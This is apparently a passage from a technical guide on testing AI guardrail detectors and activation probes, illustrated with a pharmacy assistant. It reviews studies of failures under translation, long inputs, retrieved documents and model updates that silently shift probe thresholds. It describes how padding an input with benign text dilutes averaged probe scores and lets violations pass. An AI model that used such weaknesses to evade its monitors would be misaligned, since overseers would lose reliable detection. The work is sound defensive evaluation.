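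Most of this training and test data is translated. A translated test set keeps the prompts' content constant, so a change in the error rate must come from the language or the translation. But translated prompts can differ from what people actually write. The HaloGuard team found that translation models turned slang and terse requests into polished prose unless told to preserve the tone. The translations were also hard to check. In a trial with Amharic, an automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts that other checks, including a manual review, found accurate.

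People writing in their own language may mix it with English, and Hindi speakers may write in Latin letters. HaloGuard's Hindi training data uses only the Devanagari script, and its developers acknowledge only partial coverage of mixed-language prompts. A test set of messages written by native speakers would expose this weakness. However, native speakers also ask about different things, so a higher error rate on their messages may not be due to language alone. PolyGuardPrompts contains both translated and native prompts, but *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't report separate results for the two.

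The pharmacy could use both kinds of test by translating 200 labelled English questions into Portuguese and labelling 200 real questions from Lisbon. If the detector did well on the translations and badly on the real questions, the pharmacy would know to look at how Lisbon's customers write and what they ask about.

### Short prompts and long inputs

Some activation probes give each token (a word or part of a word) a score and average the results. Suppose a customer pastes a leaflet of 990 tokens and adds a ten-token question about doubling her dose. The probe flags an average above 0. Each token in the question scores 4 and each token in the leaflet scores −1. Alone, the question would score 4, but with the leaflet the average is

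(10 × 4 − 990 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.95

so the violation passes. Using the highest score instead of the average would catch the question however long the leaflet was. But then every added passage is another chance of a false alarm. If a permitted passage has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the passages are independent, a text with 100 of them has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Google DeepMind researchers measured both effects in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them on short inputs and set every threshold without long ones. For the long tests, they added code from GitHub to short requests, and the permitted inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table also includes two Gemini models prompted to act as detectors.

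| Detector | Short violations missed (%) | Long violations missed (%) | Short permitted flagged (%) | Long permitted flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention training, maximum in use | 8.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 44.0 |
| Maximum in training and use | 9.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 82.1 |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
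| Attention-weighted average, trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An attention-weighted average, which gives more weight to tokens that the probe has learned to treat as important, still missed 88% of the long violations. Using the maximum instead, with a probe trained in the same way, caught every long violation but flagged 44% of the long permitted inputs. These results contradict the paper's text, which describes the attention probe's weakness as flagging too much. The false alarms appeared only when the maximum replaced the average.

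Among the probes in the table trained only on short inputs, the best compromise was the one that averages the scores within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Averaging reduces the effect of a single odd token, and taking the highest average prevents the rest of the document from diluting the score. Training the attention probe on long inputs worked about as well but increased the training cost 22-fold.

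The window probe may do less well in practice, because the researchers chose it after seeing these test results, and the results cover only one kind of long input, a short request attached to a mass of code. Another test used synthetic conversations in which a harmful purpose became clear over several turns. The window probe missed 26% of these despite training on similar conversations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. A ten-token window is unlikely to capture a purpose that develops over several messages.

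HaloGuard also splits long texts into overlapping windows, because its training examples had at most 1,200 tokens. It classifies each window separately and flags the whole text if any window is unsafe. At the smaller model's average false-positive rate of 4.3% on English benchmarks, a safe text split into four windows would have a 16% chance of being wrongly flagged if errors were independent. Overlapping windows tend to share errors, so the true figure is probably lower, but a threshold chosen for single prompts will still flag too many long texts.

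### Retrieved documents, code and other formats

Even a short addition to an input can change a detector's classification if it makes the format unfamiliar. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. A detector that reads the whole prompt then has to identify which part to classify. The documents may also resemble the harmless, informative text in the detector's training data.

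*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrail models on 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five passages from Wikipedia. Adding the passages changed the models' verdicts on an average of 10.9% of the questions, although the correct verdicts stayed the same. Most of the changes were from right to wrong, and the share of missed violations rose by about seven percentage points. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing 24% of its verdicts. About 90% of those changes were from right to wrong, which implies that its share of missed violations rose by about 19 points.

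The researchers repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The models changed about 14% of their verdicts, but this time two-thirds of the changes were corrections, so false alarms fell overall. The documents seem to push verdicts towards "safe" whatever the question, much as lowering all the scores would. A lower threshold for prompts with documents might therefore recover some of the misses, but not all, since a third of the changes on harmless questions were new false alarms.

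Length is unlikely to be the main cause, because adding a single passage produced most of the changes. Random passages unrelated to the question also changed many verdicts. Part of the effect may come from the template that introduces the documents and the question, which was also absent when the models saw the question alone.

Telling the models to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts in several cases. But for four of the five models, a larger share of the remaining changes on harmful questions was for the worse. It seems simpler to check the question before adding the documents and to check the documents separately. This won't work for every rule. For example, an output check that applies the pharmacy's exemption for printed doses needs the text of the packet to tell whether the assistant repeated it correctly.

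When She and colleagues tested the same models as output checks, adding the documents changed 8.4% of verdicts on average. The researchers examined 150 of these changes by hand and judged 64% to be for the worse. gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable input check but the least stable output check, so a team that wants to use one model for both has to test it in both roles.

Code need not cause false alarms if the training data includes some. The short permitted requests in the Gemini test all concerned programming and came from a Google product that the researchers hadn't used for training. The probes' training data did include programming requests from another product, and the probes that took an average flagged at most 1.1% of the short permitted requests.

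Tool outputs can be much harder to classify. Fomin's probes showed that a detector of malicious instructions in tool outputs can succeed with one underlying model and fail with another. Transcripts of an agent's work are also difficult because they are often long and mix conversation with code and tool outputs. HaloGuard's developers warn that their benchmark results apply only to prompts and aren't evidence that the detector can protect an agent.

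One training method that should help classifiers with unfamiliar formats is to put both harmful and permitted examples into tables, code blocks and JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs. The format then doesn't reveal whether an example is harmful.

### Alarming words in permitted requests

A parent who asks the pharmacy's assistant for a poisons helpline number uses a word, "poisons", that may have appeared in training mostly in violations. Doctors, lawyers and security staff use such words every day, so a detector that relies on vocabulary will block many of their permitted requests, even if it rarely blocks anyone else's.

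The Gemini researchers tested this with permitted security questions that resemble attacks, such as how attackers exploited a software vulnerability to breach the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017. Security experts wrote or selected the questions and labelled them.

| Detector | Programming requests flagged (%) | Security look-alikes flagged (%) | Short violations missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
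| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7 | 25.5 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 |
| Highest ten-token window | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 |

Flash flagged security questions about 50 times as often as programming requests. As with the pharmacy's emails, an overall false-positive rate would hide this if such questions were rare, but these false positives would be the largest problem for an assistant used mainly by security staff. The researchers deliberately accept some of these errors. Their overall measure weights the false-positive rate on ordinary requests 25 times as heavily as the rate on security look-alikes.

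The usual remedy is to add permitted examples that resemble violations to the training data. The window probe's training data included such look-alikes, while Flash had only a prompt. At the same rate of missed violations, the probe flagged half as many look-alikes as Flash. However, the percentages suggest that only about 150 look-alikes were tested, so the difference is around ten questions. The two detectors also differ in many other ways.

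HaloGuard's developers took this remedy much further. Their policy has 2,416 narrow categories of harm, and they wrote a permitted counterpart for each, with the same topic and similar words but a different purpose. A category about making a weapon might have a counterpart about the history of its use or the law that bans it. Prompts from these counterparts make up 48% of the 1.26 million training and test records, harmful prompts make up 35%, and ordinary harmless prompts make up the rest. The ordinary prompts are meant to reduce a different kind of false alarm, in which the detector blocks a request that isn't close to any violation.

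HaloGuard scores well on English benchmarks, but its main results don't show how much the counterparts helped, because they compare it with other organisations' detectors and not with a version trained without the counterparts. The developers reviewed many of the remaining errors under their own policy and judged only 3% of the apparent false alarms they examined to be labelling mistakes in the benchmarks, so over-blocking remains a real fault. Their benchmarks don't give separate results for medical or legal requests, although the training data covers both.

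This remedy requires labeling each look-alike carefully, because an example that is labeled as permitted but contains usable instructions for harm trains the detector to let violations through. The developers also had to check that the laws, cases and agencies in their examples were real, and found errors in about 3% of the citations.

Too many permitted examples can also make a detector miss violations. When HaloGuard's team first merged the data for its 46 languages, safe translations grew to 66% of the training pool. Many of them were look-alikes, and the detector caught fewer English violations. The team then cut the share of safe translations to 45%. A team that adds look-alikes should also add similar examples that are violations, and measure false alarms and missed violations before and after.

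### Do larger or reasoning detectors avoid the problem?

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares simple classifiers with fine-tuned language models on nine collections of malicious and harmless prompts. In the familiar condition, the training and test data both came from all nine collections. In the unfamiliar condition, the researchers trained both kinds of model on four collections and tested them on the other five.

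| Detector | Violations caught, familiar (%) | Violations caught, unfamiliar (%) | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics, linear classifier | 95.5 | 27.0 | $0.17 |
| Word statistics, decision trees | 95.9 | 26.0 | $2.77 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 95.5 | 47.9 | $7.68 |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned | 97.1 | 66.5 | $13.54 |

On familiar data, the cheapest detector, a linear classifier, did almost as well as Gemma, which cost 80 times as much. On unfamiliar data, Gemma caught more than twice as many violations as the linear classifier, but still missed a third of them. It also flagged more permitted prompts. The unfamiliar test had only 100 of these, and judging by the published figures, the linear classifier flagged seven and Gemma about 20. Gemma does have a real advantage, but part of it comes from flagging more prompts overall.

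Mamba-130M, another model in the study, caught 97.5% of the unfamiliar violations although it is far smaller than Gemma. This doesn't show that its design solves the problem, because its training may have included the five collections that the other detectors hadn't seen. The researchers seem to have used a single version of Mamba, trained on a broad mixture, for all their tests. When they trained Gemma on all nine collections, its F1 score on the same five was 99.7%.

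Larger models did better in some of the other tests. On long inputs, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of violations, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55%. Adding documents to the prompts changed fewer verdicts from the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss than from the 20-billion-parameter version.

In other cases, a larger model performed little better or just made different errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than the smaller Flash, flagging half as many security look-alikes but missing nearly twice as many violations. Of the three Llama Guards that She and colleagues tested, the largest, Llama Guard 4, was the least stable as an input check. HaloGuard's larger version flagged fewer permitted Indic and Southeast Asian prompts than the smaller one, but missed more violations.

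Suitable training data or a suitable design can matter more than size. The window probe is much smaller than Flash, but it missed the same share of short violations and half as many long ones. It also flagged slightly more permitted inputs of both lengths. HaloGuard's 0.8-billion-parameter version had a higher average F1 score on seven English benchmarks than detectors with up to 27 billion parameters. That comparison favours HaloGuard, because its developers used the training portions of several of those benchmarks.

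The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker still. Setting gpt-oss-120B to reason at length reduced the share of changed verdicts by only about 0.5 percentage points for input checks and 1.5 for output checks. The 20B version ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. A guardrail must then either let the input through, which admits some violations, or block it, which stops some permitted requests.

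A common compromise is to run a cheap detector on every input and send uncertain cases to a larger one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a probe that referred about 8% of inputs to Gemini Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The paper also reports a combination of probe and Flash that beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Both results had wide margins of error.

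This works only if the smaller detector is uncertain when it is wrong. In a pipeline that Majhi and colleagues built, the stages before the larger model missed 2,307 of 3,196 unfamiliar violations (72%). The researchers describe all of these misses as confident, but the larger model later caught 397 of them, so the smaller detector must have been uncertain about at least those. That leaves at most 1,910 confident misses, or 60% of the violations. A safer rule for inputs from a new language or channel is to send them all to the larger detector, whatever score the smaller one gives, until the team has labelled enough of them to know the smaller detector's error rates on them.

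## Updates to the model that a guardrail reads

An activation probe reads the internal states of a language model. Those states change when someone replaces the model with a new version, so the probe can receive unfamiliar inputs even when customers write exactly what they wrote the day before.

### Why a probe fits one version of a model

A typical probe takes the list of numbers that the model computes at one of its layers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

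s(x) = w · h(x) + b

where h(x) is the list for prompt x, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant that training sets along with w.

Suppose the 212th number in the pharmacy's current model tends to be high for questions about doses, so the probe gives it a large weight. The next version may spread the same information over other numbers, because its developers trained it to write good answers, not to preserve the old arrangement. If the new version's lists are longer, the probe won't run and somebody will notice. If they have the same length, the probe will keep producing scores using values of w, b and the threshold T chosen for the old model.

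An update to the underlying model is a covariate shift for the probe, since the probe's inputs change while the correct verdicts stay the same. The log therefore has to record the versions of both the underlying model and the probe. Otherwise it will show no version change on the day the scores moved. A detector that reads the prompt text isn't affected, but one that reads the answers may be, because a new model writes differently.

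### A shift that leaves AUROC unchanged

Suppose the scores of permitted prompts follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and those of violating prompts have the same spread around a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of permitted prompts. The table shows what happens if an update moves every score by the same amount and the threshold stays at 2.33.

| Effect of the update | Permitted flagged (%) | Violating flagged (%) | AUROC |
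|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 74.9 | 0.983 |
| All scores rise by 1.3 | 15.2 | 97.6 | 0.983 |
| All scores fall by 1.3 | 0.01 | 26.4 | 0.983 |

AUROC doesn't change, just as it didn't when every question in Portuguese scored 0.2 higher. But with a million permitted prompts a day, the rise in scores increases daily false alarms from about 10,000 to about 150,000. The fall in scores is harder to notice because complaints about blocked questions almost stop, so the update seems to have improved the guardrail even though three-quarters of violations now pass.

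### Sixteen real updates

Shire and Kim (2026) found in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that changes of this size occur in practice. For each of 16 pairs of public language models, they trained a linear probe on the older model, set the threshold to flag 1% of permitted prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model. They ran two of the pairs on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

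Most updates in the first phase went from a base model, which only continues text, to an instruct model, which its developers had trained from that base model to follow instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in this phase. Most updates in the second phase went from one instruct model to another. The rate at least doubled in two of those nine tests and fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value in one. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests.

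| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Violations flagged (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6 → 79.1 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3 → 68.1 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, base | 3.2 | 42.0 → 57.0 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1 → 42.7 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8 → 36.5 | 0.978 → 0.973 |
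| Llama 3 8B Instruct to 3.1 | 2.3 | 77.3 → 83.9 | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 | 74.3 → 69.7 | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi 3 mini to 3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73.2 → 74.1 | 0.978 → 0.977 |

The first four rows use different prompts from the last four, so the levels of detection are comparable only within a row. In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, close to the invented case above. (The multiplier of 17.4 is an average over many random splits of the data, so it differs slightly from the ratio of those two rates.)

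The last four rows show updates from one instruct model to its successor, which are the closest to what a company with a deployed assistant would face. One of these updates at least doubled the false-positive rate, and another at least halved it. Four smaller steps within the training of two instruct models multiplied the rate by only 0.8 to 1.1.

Shire and Kim warn against concluding that base-to-instruct updates are the dangerous kind, because the phases also differed in how the models received the prompts. In the first phase every model got the bare text, while in the second the instruct models got it in their usual chat format. However, they cite an anonymous study, then under review, which found that updates to an already trained chat model moved a probe's threshold less than updates to the base model did.

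The direction of the error also depends on the design of the probe. These probes averaged the internal states over the user's message. When Shire and Kim instead used the state at the last position of the formatted prompt, the Llama 3 Instruct update in the table made the probe too lenient rather than too strict. They also chose the layer again for this test, so the position may not be the only cause. Either way, a team can't assume that another team's result for the same update applies to its own probe.

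The Phi update raised the probe's false-positive rate on general prompts by only 17%, but the probe flagged safe prompts that sound dangerous 2.2 times as often as before. With the same changes, the pharmacy's overall rate would stay stable, but its guardrail would block many more questions about poisons helplines.

Even updates meant to make a model safer can cause a probe to flag more harmless prompts. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on general instructions and, separately, on a safety dataset. At the worst-affected layer, the probe's false-positive rate reached 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. They trained each version only once, so the exact figures could differ in another run.

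### Strict and loose thresholds

Eleven of the 18 tests showed a twofold change at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, but only six did at 5%. The lower count doesn't mean that a looser threshold is safer, because a rate that less than doubles can still add more false alarms. If normally distributed scores rise by 0.3 standard deviations, a 1% rate more than doubles to 2.1%, adding about one percentage point, while a 5% rate rises to 8.9%, adding almost four.

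Ratios are larger at strict thresholds because few permitted prompts already score that high, so a small shift adds relatively many new ones. A team therefore has to check the threshold it uses.

### The mean and the spread

If an update moved every permitted prompt's score in its own way, no simple correction would work. Shire and Kim tested a simpler account, in which the update shifts and stretches the permitted scores as a group. They took each old score s and replaced it with

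μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the permitted scores under the old model, and μ₁ and σ₁ those under the new one. Then they counted how many of the replaced scores reached the threshold.

In the second phase, for which they registered their predictions beforehand, they examined 63 combinations of update and layer. The calculation gave the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 combinations, compared with 46 when they used only the change in the mean. Many of the 63 were easy because the rate had hardly changed. Among the 22 where it had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full calculation was right 17 times and the mean alone nine times.

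The spread matters because a higher mean and a wider spread reinforce each other far from the mean. In the invented example, raising the mean to 0.5 increases the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%, and widening the standard deviation to 1.3 increases it to 3.7%. Both changes together increase it to 8%.

A team can use this calculation to explain a change but not to forecast one, because it requires the new model's scores for the same prompts.

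### Estimating the new rate and resetting the threshold

Once a team does have the new model, it can use the same two numbers to estimate the damage. It needs the permitted prompts on which it originally set the threshold. It runs them through the new model, computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and compares the expected false-positive rates:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

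Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3, G is 8%/1%, or about 8. An alarm that goes off when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5 would easily catch this update. The method needs no new labels, although someone must have already judged the stored prompts to be permitted.

Shire and Kim tested the formula on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. It caught 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC caught 2%. The formula correctly raised no alarm in 90% of the other cases. Counting how many stored prompts reached the old threshold before and after the update did about as well, at 94% and 89%, so a team can avoid assumptions about normal distributions with little loss of accuracy. A general statistical test for any change in the scores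 caught 97%, but also raised an alarm in almost half of the harmless cases.

To repair the guardrail, the team resets T using the same prompts, so that at most 1% of their new scores reach it. In the invented example, T moves from 2.33 to 3.53. Across the nine tests of the first phase, resetting T brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, without new labels or changes to the probe.

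The true rate after any single reset can differ from the average. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on about the ten highest scores, so the true rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. With 5,000 prompts, the typical error falls from about 30% of the target to about 14%.

The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic. If the pharmacy saved its set before it opened in Lisbon, the reset restores the 1% rate for English questions, but the rate for Portuguese ones may be much higher or lower. The pharmacy must also keep the prompts themselves, not just their old scores, which raises privacy questions because the messages are about people's health.

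Resetting the threshold controls the number of false alarms but does not guarantee that the probe will detect as many violations as before. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the probe flagged 79% of violations at the old threshold, up from 40% before the update. At the reset threshold it flagged 35%, so it had become slightly worse at detecting violations for the same number of false alarms. Shire and Kim found the same pattern with this update on their second dataset, where detection rose from 71% to 89% at the old threshold but fell to 63% at the reset threshold. In the other seven tests, detection after the reset was close to its old level or higher.

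### Fine-tuning, quantisation and the loss of ranking

Resetting a threshold works only while violating prompts still tend to score higher than permitted ones. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measures how often updates damage that ranking in two instruct models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, using probes for four tasks at six layers.

Some of the updates used forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. The others used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A developer can keep the added weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

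| Update | Median change in AUROC | Large drops (%) | Failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, 8-bit and 4-bit | −0.002 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Quantisation, weights only | −0.006 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8 | 0 |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3 | 13.8 |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2 | 13.8 |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8 | 13.8 |

Quantisation aims to make a model that takes fewer resources to run but behaves like the original, and it apparently keeps the internal states similar as well. Fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour, so it isn't constrained to keep those states similar. Merging the weights made no practical difference, which suggests that the damage comes from the new weights and not from how the software applies them.

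The results for quantisation don't show that a threshold set beforehand still works afterwards. Duan reports no false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, and the first worked example shows that the rate can change fifteenfold while AUROC stays the same. Pruning, a related kind of compression that sets some of a model's weights to zero, gives some reason for caution. Shire and Kim cite another anonymous study in which pruning reduced the share of prompts that a probe flagged at a fixed threshold.

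The damage varied by task. Probes for personal information suffered large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations, and 8% for distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning specifically taught the models to handle personal information differently.

Duan also measured the share of violations each probe could catch at a strict threshold, a 1% false-positive rate, and the tasks ranked differently by this measure. The median loss was 12 percentage points for high-stakes situations, 10 for harmful requests and 7 for personal information. A harmful-request probe can thus miss an additional tenth of all violations at the threshold that matters, even though its AUROC falls by only 0.024. These losses are imprecise because the tests were small. Each task had at most 1,000 examples,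 with 30% set aside for testing, so each test had about 150 permitted examples and a 1% rate allowed one false alarm.

### Why Duan found more damage to the ranking

Shire and Kim's own fine-tuned models lost a median of 0.009 in AUROC, a quarter of Duan's figure for LoRA. They do not explain the difference, because the two studies used different models, data, tasks and amounts of training.

The choice of layer probably explains some of the difference. Shire and Kim picked the layer where each probe worked best before the update, as a company would, whereas Duan's figures pool six fixed layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim also saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. Duan's probes also used only the last token of the prompt. When Shire and Kim tested a similar design, one update lowered AUROC by 0.048, although the same update had slightly raised AUROC for probes that used averaged states.

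Bakker and Louizos (2026) found much more damage than Duan did on the same kind of prompts. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests and tested probes on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. Ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC on average (a point is 0.01). Duan's most stable probe, which also used XSTest, had large drops in at most 12% of fine-tuned cases. Two LoRA runs with different training data can have quite different effects, so the name of an update method is evidently a poor guide to the damage.

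### Realigning the new model with the old one

When an update does worsen a probe's ranking, the model's internal states usually still contain the information the probe needs, but in a different form. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Training new probes requires labelled examples, but another method needs only unlabelled prompts. It runs the same prompts through both models and fits a map from the new internal states to the old ones. The old probe then reads the converted states.

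This was enough in all 111 cases that needed repair. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would have passed at 0.71. Most results were better than the standard required. Probes for personal information, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

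Shire and Kim tested whether realignment also repairs the threshold, and it often didn't. With one common way of fitting the map, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, nine of which used their own fine-tuned models. With another method, which only rotates or reflects the states, it was off by that much in 13. None of these probes had lost enough ranking ability to need realignment, so the tests don't cover the case for which Duan proposed it. They do show that a team that realigns a probe should measure its false-positive rate afterwards and reset the threshold if necessary.

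### Probes that read distances instead of coordinates

Bakker and Louizos tried to avoid the problem by changing what the probe reads. They pick a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by how far its internal state is from that of each anchor. The i-th number that the probe receives is the angle

rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (|g(x)| |g(aᵢ)|) )

where g(x) is the internal state for prompt x and aᵢ is the i-th anchor. In their main design, g joins the states from several layers into one long list. They call the result a relative representation.

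Suppose one anchor is a question about how many tablets to take and another is a question about when a branch opens. In any competent model, a question about ibuprofen should lie closer to the first than to the second, whatever the model's individual numbers mean. A probe trained on such distances could therefore keep working after an update, or even on another company's model that uses lists of numbers of a different length.

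After the refusal training, these probes kept more of their ranking than ordinary probes did. For each model, the table shows the range of average losses across four fine-tuning set-ups.

| Probe | Qwen2.5 3B: AUROC points lost | Qwen2.5 7B: AUROC points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.0–9.8 | 4.8–8.1 |
| Distances, one layer at a time | 4.0–7.4 | 6.5–13.0 |
| Distances, six layers together | 3.3–4.2 | 0.1–1.2 |

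The distances may not be the main reason for the improvement. When the probe used a single layer, adding them helped on the smaller model and hurt on the larger one. The best probe combined six layers, and the update tests don't include an ordinary probe that also combines six, so much of the gain could come from using more layers.

A further test supports the same conclusion. If an update moves prompts and anchors together, recomputing the anchors with the new model should keep the distances stable. For the six-layer probes, recomputing gave no consistent benefit and sometimes did worse than keeping the old anchor states.

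A probe works less reliably on a different model than on an updated version of the same model. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict whether Llama Guard would judge a model's answers unsafe. On BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts, a probe's AUROC was 0.95 on its own model and averaged 0.86 on other models in the same group. It averaged 0.58 on GPT-OSS-20B, which was outside the group, with a wide margin of error because that model gave few unsafe answers.

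The update tests of relative representations report only AUROC, so how far the scores moved at a fixed threshold is unknown. These representations might remove the need to retrain a probe, but there is no evidence yet that they remove the need to reset its threshold.

### Simulated drift and the claim of total collapse

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the internal states of two small Qwen models. They tested artificial drift rather than actual model updates. They scaled each state to length 1, added drift to the test data, and rescaled the result to length 1. AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, the level of random guessing. Confidence would have given little warning, because its average fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 and the classifiers made 72% of their errors with confidence above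 0.8.

Sahoo and colleagues place the collapse at a drift setting of 0.02, which they equate with a turn of about 1 degree. If true, even a minor update could destroy a probe. The claim doesn't fit their main formula, however, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. The following calculation is not in their paper. The noise has a typical length of

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

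and is nearly at right angles to the original state, which has length 1. The angle between the old and new states is therefore about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. The noise sounds small because 0.02 is 2% of the state's whole length. But with 896 coordinates, the typical size of each is only 1/√896, or 0.033, so the noise is about 60% as large as the number it disturbs.

Another of their formulas does give an angle of about 1 degree. It moves every state by 0.02 in one fixed direction v. But this should hardly affect a linear classifier's ranking, by a second calculation that is also not in the paper. The score becomes

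w · (h + 0.02v) + b = (w · h + b) + 0.02 (w · v)

The last term is the same for every text, so all the scores move together and AUROC stays the same, as in the first worked example. Scaling the states back to length 1 divides each state by a number between 0.98 and 1.02, which could reorder some close scores but would not normally reduce a good ranking to chance. Sahoo and colleagues report similar collapses for all their types of drift, which is hard to reconcile with this formula. One possible explanation is that the code that produced the results differs from the formulas.

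The paper warns that adding drift before rescaling may not reflect how real updates change a model, and it lists the size of drift in production updates among its "critical unknowns". It also leaves open whether the fragility is specific to logistic regression, the type of classifier used. These caveats cast some doubt on its conclusion that such classifiers can fail catastrophically under realistic updates.

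Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction training makes toxic and harmless texts harder to separate. But they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruct model of 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result. Shire and Kim compared base and instruct models of the same size and found that the texts were slightly easier to separate in the instruct models. New probes trained on those models had a higher AUROC than probes on the base models in all eight comparisons, by a median of 0.006.

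### What a team should test after an update

The four studies appear to disagree about how fragile probes are, largely because they measured different things. Shire and Kim measured both ranking and thresholds on real updates, and found that a threshold can fail even when the ranking holds up. Duan found that fine-tuning in real updates can damage the ranking too, while Bakker and Louizos's probes kept more of their ranking. Neither of these two studies provides evidence about fixed thresholds. Sahoo and colleagues showed that enough artificial noise destroys a ranking, but did not establish that any real update adds that much.

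Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every update. This is safe but often unnecessary, and it requires labelled data each time. The pharmacy could instead keep two fixed sets of prompts, one permitted and one violating, and run both through each new model before deploying it. It could use the permitted set to measure the new false-positive rate and, if needed, choose a new threshold.

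The pharmacy should then measure detection on the violating set at the new threshold, because the old one can make a weakened probe look better. If detection is close to its previous level, resetting the threshold is enough. If it has clearly fallen, the pharmacy should realign or retrain the probe and then reset the threshold again. With 300 violating prompts and a detection rate of about 75%, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points, so the pharmacy would notice a loss like the one after the Mistral Instruct update but could miss a fall of three or four points.

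## Measuring a detector apart from the system around it

The pharmacy can check its probe after a model update using only the new model and two stored sets of prompts, without its website, its order database or any customers. Such a test takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but it is useful only if the detector makes errors at the same rates in the working system as in the test.

### Why a detector's location drops out

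Whether a guardrail flags an input depends only on the score s(x; d, p) and the threshold T, so a fixed list of labelled inputs gives the same true-positive and false-positive rates wherever the detector runs. If the pharmacy runs the same 500 labelled questions through the detector on its website and on its branch tablets, with the same policy version and threshold, it gets the same rates in both places. It can therefore compare two suppliers' detectors before installing either. If a detector does well in the test but violations still reach customers, the pharmacy has reason to look for the fault elsewhere.

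These conditions are harder to meet than they look. Everything the detector reads is part of x, so a test has to use the same templates and length limits as the live system. For example, Pal and colleagues report that 2.1% of production prompts at Uber exceed the guardrail's length limit, and the server rejects them before the model reads them. A test without that limit would include verdicts that the model never gives in production.

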